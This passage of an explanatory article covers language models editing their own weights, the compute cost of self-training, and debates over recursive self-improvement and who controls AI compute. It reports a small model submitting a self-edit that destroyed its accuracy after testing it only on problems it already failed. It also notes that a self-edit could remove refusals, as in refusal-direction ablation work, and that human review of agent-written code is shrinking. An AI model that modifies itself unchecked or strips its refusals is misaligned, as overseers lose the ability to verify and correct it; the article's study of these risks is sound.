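Neither study shows that a model can write new knowledge into weights this way. Existing methods can insert a single fact, but as Fan and colleagues describe them, they first use gradient descent to find the hidden state that would produce the fact. A model that has no information about depot 417 has no fault to repair, so the freight company would still have to fine-tune it or put the depot list in its context.

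### Repairing a damaged copy

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model and asked the undamaged model to fix it. They replaced eight rows of one grid in layer 30 with random numbers, typically 200 times as large as the grid's normal weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems, while the original solved 58.5%. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted.

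The model first edited the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median in each output grid. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged grid and at most 162 in the others. The model wrote code to cap every weight in the damaged grid, and in 19 others from the first eleven layers, at 15 times the median.

This raised the copy's score from 0% to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged grid, the copy scored 55.0%, close to the original's score. With only the other 19 changes, it solved one problem out of 200. So the model found the fault, but it also changed undamaged parts of the copy, which lowered the score by about 22 points.

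The repair also improved results on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy averaged 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%. This makes sense because the same broken layer was causing errors on both text and images.

The repaired rows still contain noise. Capping the weights made the noise about a twentieth as strong, but the new values are unrelated to the original ones. The model evidently works fairly well without those eight rows, as long as they don't overwhelm everything else.

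This fault was unusually easy to see. In earlier trials, noise 20 or 60 times the normal size left the model about as accurate as before, so the researchers picked a level that broke it completely. A weaker fault spread over many layers would be harder to find by looking for huge weights.

### What the smaller models did

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights.

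The smallest model never edited its weights. Nine tenths of its code failed to run, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model changed its weights more or less at random. In 17 paired tests, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and it undid them all only at the end.

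The 9-billion-weight model did the most damage because it submitted its edit. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether the edit made it fail problems it had previously solved. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero, and every answer was garbled text that continued until the length limit. None of the three smaller models managed to repair a damaged copy either.

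Fan and colleagues say that the ability to rewrite one's own weights "emerges with scale". They think the larger model stands out for the experiments it ran around each edit. The logs support this, since the model measured something before it changed anything and dropped edits that failed. Competent researchers work the same way, and these habits would help with ordinary fine-tuning too.

The evidence for a trend with size is limited, though, because it comes from one family of models, with one full session per smaller model on each task. Under the same token limit as the others, the 27-billion-weight model also ended its session without keeping an edit. It first succeeded after the researchers reduced the resources its tests used. They didn't try a larger model.

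### How much of the method was the model's own

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who had no part in the MIT work, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same thing. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found the direction behind a model's refusals and removed it from the weights.

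A caution similar to Barez's about Astra applies to the 27-billion-weight model, which had help in its workspace. The researchers supplied one function that computes the difference between two group averages and another that computes W − αuuᵀW. They also instructed the model to start with its wrong and unfinished answers, look for the components responsible, and try several strengths of edit. Together, the functions and instructions gave the model most of the method for its edit to layer 8. The model still had to choose the layer, the examples and the strength, and its edit in session 8 didn't need either function.

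The Rio Times had found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' study by 26 November, ten days after it appeared. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the MIT group released the full logs of its experiments, including Astra's instructions, its code and the edited networks, which makes the work easier to check.

Fan and colleagues believe that a deployed model could one day keep fixing its own faults between tasks, without a training pipeline. They write that every new version a model makes of itself should be tested for safety as well as performance, and that a person should confirm it before anyone uses it.

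Their tests of the self-edited models covered only mathematics, so we don't know whether session 8's edit changed anything else, such as how the model handles long documents or harmful requests. The edit is a few lines of code, so a person could read it in a minute and undo it just as quickly. But they wouldn't learn from the code, which raises a setting by 0.5 in 48 layers, whether the model still refuses what it should. This is worth checking because Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with the same operation that the model used in session 2.

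## What self-training costs and who controls the compute

Once Qwen3.5-27B had found its best edit, applying it took a few lines of code and almost no compute. Fine-tuning takes more compute, which two simple formulas can roughly estimate.

### Estimating the cost of a job

To read or write one token, a model uses each of its weights in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N weights. Training takes about three times as many. The model processes the token as usual, and software then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes roughly another 4N operations. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

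6 × N × D

operations. N counts only the active weights. Some large models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the rest add nothing to the arithmetic, although they still take up memory.

In a well-run job, an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose an agent trains a 4-billion-weight model on 15 million tokens, the most that ParetoRSI-Gym allows in one round. This takes

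6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

or 900 seconds on one chip, which is 15 minutes.

Now suppose a developer uses RL to train a 100-billion-weight model on 10,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 8,000 tokens per attempt. The model has to write 1.28 billion tokens, at 2N operations per token, and then train on them, at 6N. The total is about 10²¹ operations, or 710 hours on one chip, with about 180 hours for writing and 530 for training. At about $3 per chip-hour, the rate that PostTrainBench's rental costs imply, the RL job would cost roughly $2,100 and the 15-minute job 75 cents.

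### When a prompt costs more than training

The freight company could put a 50,000-token manual in the prompt instead of training a model on its documents. Reading L tokens takes 2NL operations, and the model has to read the manual again for every query. The total reaches the cost of training after

6ND / 2NL = 3D/L

queries. With 15 million training tokens and a 50,000-token prompt, that is 900 queries. The size of the model cancels out. For the 4-billion-weight model, each reading takes one second, so 900 readings take as long as the 15-minute training run.

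With a shorter prompt, such as a 50-token note about the company's date format, training breaks even only after 900,000 queries and is hardly worth doing.

Caching also makes it cheaper to keep the manual in the prompt. A provider can store the results of processing the manual and reuse them, which cut input costs by 82.6% in the test of ACE. The same saving here would raise the break-even point from 900 queries to about 5,200. Long prompts also require extra computation that the formula leaves out, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and caching doesn't remove that work.

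The comparison assumes that training would work as well as the prompt, but it often doesn't for facts that people may ask about in an unexpected form.

### What the estimates leave out

The formulas estimate the compute for one successful run on chips that are never idle, and real projects use more. LLMZero used about 3,600 chip-hours on eight RL runs for a single task with a 4-billion-weight model, five times the estimate for the much larger model above. Failed runs add to the total, like the one that took up more than half of Opus 4.5's time in PostTrainBench. Evaluation adds to it too, especially in a system like SEAL that has to train and test a model to score each self-edit.

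A training job that looks affordable can still require more memory than is available. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 1.6 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least 20 chips, before counting the space for intermediate results. Those 20 chips would take about 36 hours to finish the RL job if they lost no time exchanging data.

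Writing text is also slower than the formula implies. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. Writing many answers at once lets them share each fetch, but the chip may still spend much of its time waiting for memory. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the 180 hours of writing would become nearly 1,800, and the whole job would take about 2,300 hours.

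### Checking the formula against a real run

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to help simulated customers with phone problems. They trained it on 207 conversations in which Claude Opus 5.5 had solved such problems. Three passes through the data with LoRA took 4 hours and 25 minutes on one H200, a chip with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. That time included validation and merging the LoRA into the model.

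They don't give the number of training tokens. The trained model later handled about 9,300 tokens per call on average, so a whole conversation might be around 12,000 tokens. Three passes through 207 conversations of that length would be about 7.5 million tokens, for which the formula gives a training time of 50 minutes. If this guess is right, the run took about five times as long as the formula predicts, which is a reason to treat such estimates as a minimum.

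Training raised the number of test tasks Qwen solved from 31 to 100 out of 114, while Opus solved 110. But Qwen learned from a stronger model's conversations, so this was not self-improvement.

A good prompt can do much the same. On a different set of 114 tasks, untrained Qwen also solved 31. With a checklist in its prompt it solved 69, and adding the wording of every standard message raised that to 99. This longer prompt increased the tokens the model handled per conversation from 174,000 to 206,000. By the 2N rule, the extra 32,000 tokens take about 4 seconds of chip time, so avoiding them would save as much compute as the training run used after roughly 3,700 conversations, or later with caching.

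Neither method greatly reduced how often the agent called the model, which was about 18 times per conversation after fine-tuning and 19 to 23 with a checklist in the prompt. Vatsa and Eiers's own method uses a program that follows a fixed order of checks and calls the model only when the program can't determine what to send. With this program, untrained Qwen made only 1.5 calls per conversation and solved 109 tasks, compared with 100 for the fine-tuned model on the same tasks. However, someone had to build the program, and the approach brought little benefit in fixing software bugs, where most of the work is writing rather than choosing the next step.

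### What LoRA saves

Vatsa and Eiers could train on a single H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, because they used LoRA. Training all 27 billion weights would have needed about 430 gigabytes, or at least four H200s. LoRA froze those weights and trained 109 million added ones, 0.4% of the total. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, so the model and its LoRA needed about 56 gigabytes plus working space.

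The saving in arithmetic is much smaller. Training still has to run every token through all the model's weights and then work backwards through every layer. LoRA skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen weights, which is about a third of the work. It therefore makes training possible on smaller machines but not much faster.

LoRA also limits what training can change. With a rank of 16, it can alter the output of each grid of weights in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning has no such limit. A rank of 16 may be plenty for a narrow job such as phone support, but it is more likely to fall short when the model has a lot to learn, such as a new language or a large body of technical knowledge. A higher rank helps but uses more memory. Vatsa and Eiers didn't try full fine-tuning, so we don't know whether it would have solved more than 100 tasks.

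### Paying for the same mistake twice

Agents that train models can waste much of their computing time on avoidable errors. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in AIDE, an agent that develops many versions of a program and builds on the most promising. AIDE trained prediction models on nine tabular datasets, such as medical records, with two hours per run on ordinary processors. In 46% of its attempts, it hit a bug it had already hit in the same run. AIDE used the error message from a crashed version only when repairing that version, so it repeated the mistake in others.

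Their remedy is a shared list of errors:

1. When a program crashes, software reduces the error message to a short record of what failed.
2. If a later attempt fixes the problem, software adds the fix to the record.
3. Every new attempt gets the list of things to avoid and known fixes in its prompt.

Repeated bugs fell from 46% to 7.8% of attempts. Runs that produced a valid result rose from 73 of 90 to all 90, and runs that would have won a gold medal, by placing in the top 10% of human competitors, rose from 22 to 38. The language model (GPT-5-mini) and the time limit stayed the same. Another agent, ML-Master, went from 18 gold medals to 29.

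Au and colleagues also instructed AIDE to spend more of its time tuning settings. Average scores rose on most tasks, by as much as 0.388, but this seems to come mainly from fewer failed runs. On the task with the largest gain, four of AIDE's ten original runs had failed and the other six averaged 0.969. With failures counted as zero, the original average was 0.581, so the gain of 0.388 only raised it to what the successful runs had already scored. A related change that rewarded tuning made ML-Master worse on some tasks because the agent wrote code that crashed, and its memory recorded the crashes without the reasons for them.

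None of these tasks involved fine-tuning a language model, and a stronger model than GPT-5-mini might repeat fewer mistakes. But the same remedy should work wherever failures come from the computer's setup, such as an outdated command or a missing file. Repeating a mistake is far more expensive when each attempt uses several H100s.

### How far skill can stretch a budget

A skilled agent can also make training code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times code that trains a small AI model, trying to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make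 it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic reported these figures for its own models. They show a large improvement at this task, but they don't mean that Anthropic can now train Claude 52 times as fast. Anthropic notes that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

Good code may leave little room for further speedup. The H100's theoretical maximum for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a job running at 4 × 10¹⁴ can get at most 2.5 times faster without using lower precision or doing less arithmetic. Code that someone can make 52 times faster must have been very wasteful. Companies that spend heavily on training already have strong reasons to remove such waste.

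A speed-up also applies only to part of the work. If the code that an agent can improve takes up half of a project's time, running that code 52 times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while agents improve the easy parts, then slows when the remaining parts take up most of the time.

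Better ideas could save more than faster code, because they can reduce how much training a model needs. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

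### Who decides what gets trained

An agent could be skilled enough to plan a large training run and still have no way to start one. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold the weights of their leading models, allocate chips to projects, and decide which runs go ahead. A customer can put notes in Claude's context but can't train Claude unless Anthropic offers that as a service. Qwen3.5-27B could edit its own weights because researchers had given it a copy of them and the hardware to run it.

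Outsiders know little about how developers divide their computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share itself, so it is hard to say how much of a developer's computing AI agents now use.

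A company can also have formal control of its compute without closely supervising how agents use it. At Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to a computing cluster after an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Managers can still cancel a run or withdraw access, but as agents write more of the code, people can check a smaller share of it.

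Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Vatsa and Eiers didn't need a developer's approval for their training run, and renting the chip at $3 an hour would have cost about $13. Once a developer has released a model, it can't recall the copies or prevent someone from training them for harmful uses. Hardware still limits what people can train. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model with LoRA takes one large chip, but RL on a 100-billion-weight model takes a cluster, and companies that rent out clusters can turn customers away.

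Governments and local communities also affect the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that continued in secret could take the lead. A single developer can stop its own runs at any time, but that might only change who is ahead.

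### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Better models can speed up AI research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating by itself, without more staff or more chips. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition is

a × b × c > 1

where

- a is the percentage gain in the efficiency of training methods from 1% more research effort
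- b is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher
- c is the number of ECI points gained each time training methods become about 2.7 times as efficient

They take a to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In past data, c is about 6.5. So b has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

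There is little direct evidence on b, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. In a survey of 130 Anthropic research employees in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Models from early 2025 had shown no clear benefit, and the best models had gained about 16 points since then. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

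At 9%, a one-point improvement in the model would lead to research that adds about 0.56 points, then another 0.32, and so on. The total, including the first point, approaches 2.3 points. The loop makes every improvement more valuable, but progress still depends on adding people and chips. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the one before it.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was lower than its employees reported. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range, a doubling, would average only about 4% per point over 16 points.

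But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate, covering all stages of training, of a tenfold improvement each year. If research effort still only triples, *a* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has also been growing faster than they assumed, as the rapid growth in coding models' use of computing suggests, the threshold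 goes back up. The data are too poor to say with confidence whether the industry is above the threshold.

Anthropic is more confident that gains will compound. In the future it considers most likely, AI does much of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. It argues that most progress comes from small improvements of the kind Claude is already good at, so research could speed up greatly even if Claude never learned to choose good problems.

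The company also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

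In July 2026, Anthropic gave a more cautious assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic said Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI research. The model could still make those employees much more productive without being able to replace them. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the assessment may no longer describe its best model.

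Computing power is the most serious obstacle to a self-sustaining loop. Agents can propose thousands of experiments, but running each one takes chips. Some improvements in training methods may also work only at large scale, in which case developers would need more chips to keep benefiting from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on how far extra research effort can replace experiments. In Anthropic's scenario of fully automated AI development, the pace depends on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

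Selling better models can pay for more chips. This creates a second loop, but a slower one, because chips and data centres take time to build.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Software can check whether training code runs faster or a benchmark score goes up, so agents can improve quickly at such tasks. It is much harder to check whether a new research direction is promising or whether a model has good judgement in unfamiliar situations. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely in easily checked work than across all abilities. Even a narrow acceleration could eventually spread to other abilities, for instance if agents discovered a method that let models learn from far fewer examples.

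Developers could reduce much of this uncertainty by running experiments on their own staff. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then measure how much each additional ECI point adds to research output. Cunningham and colleagues call for such trials and ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models.
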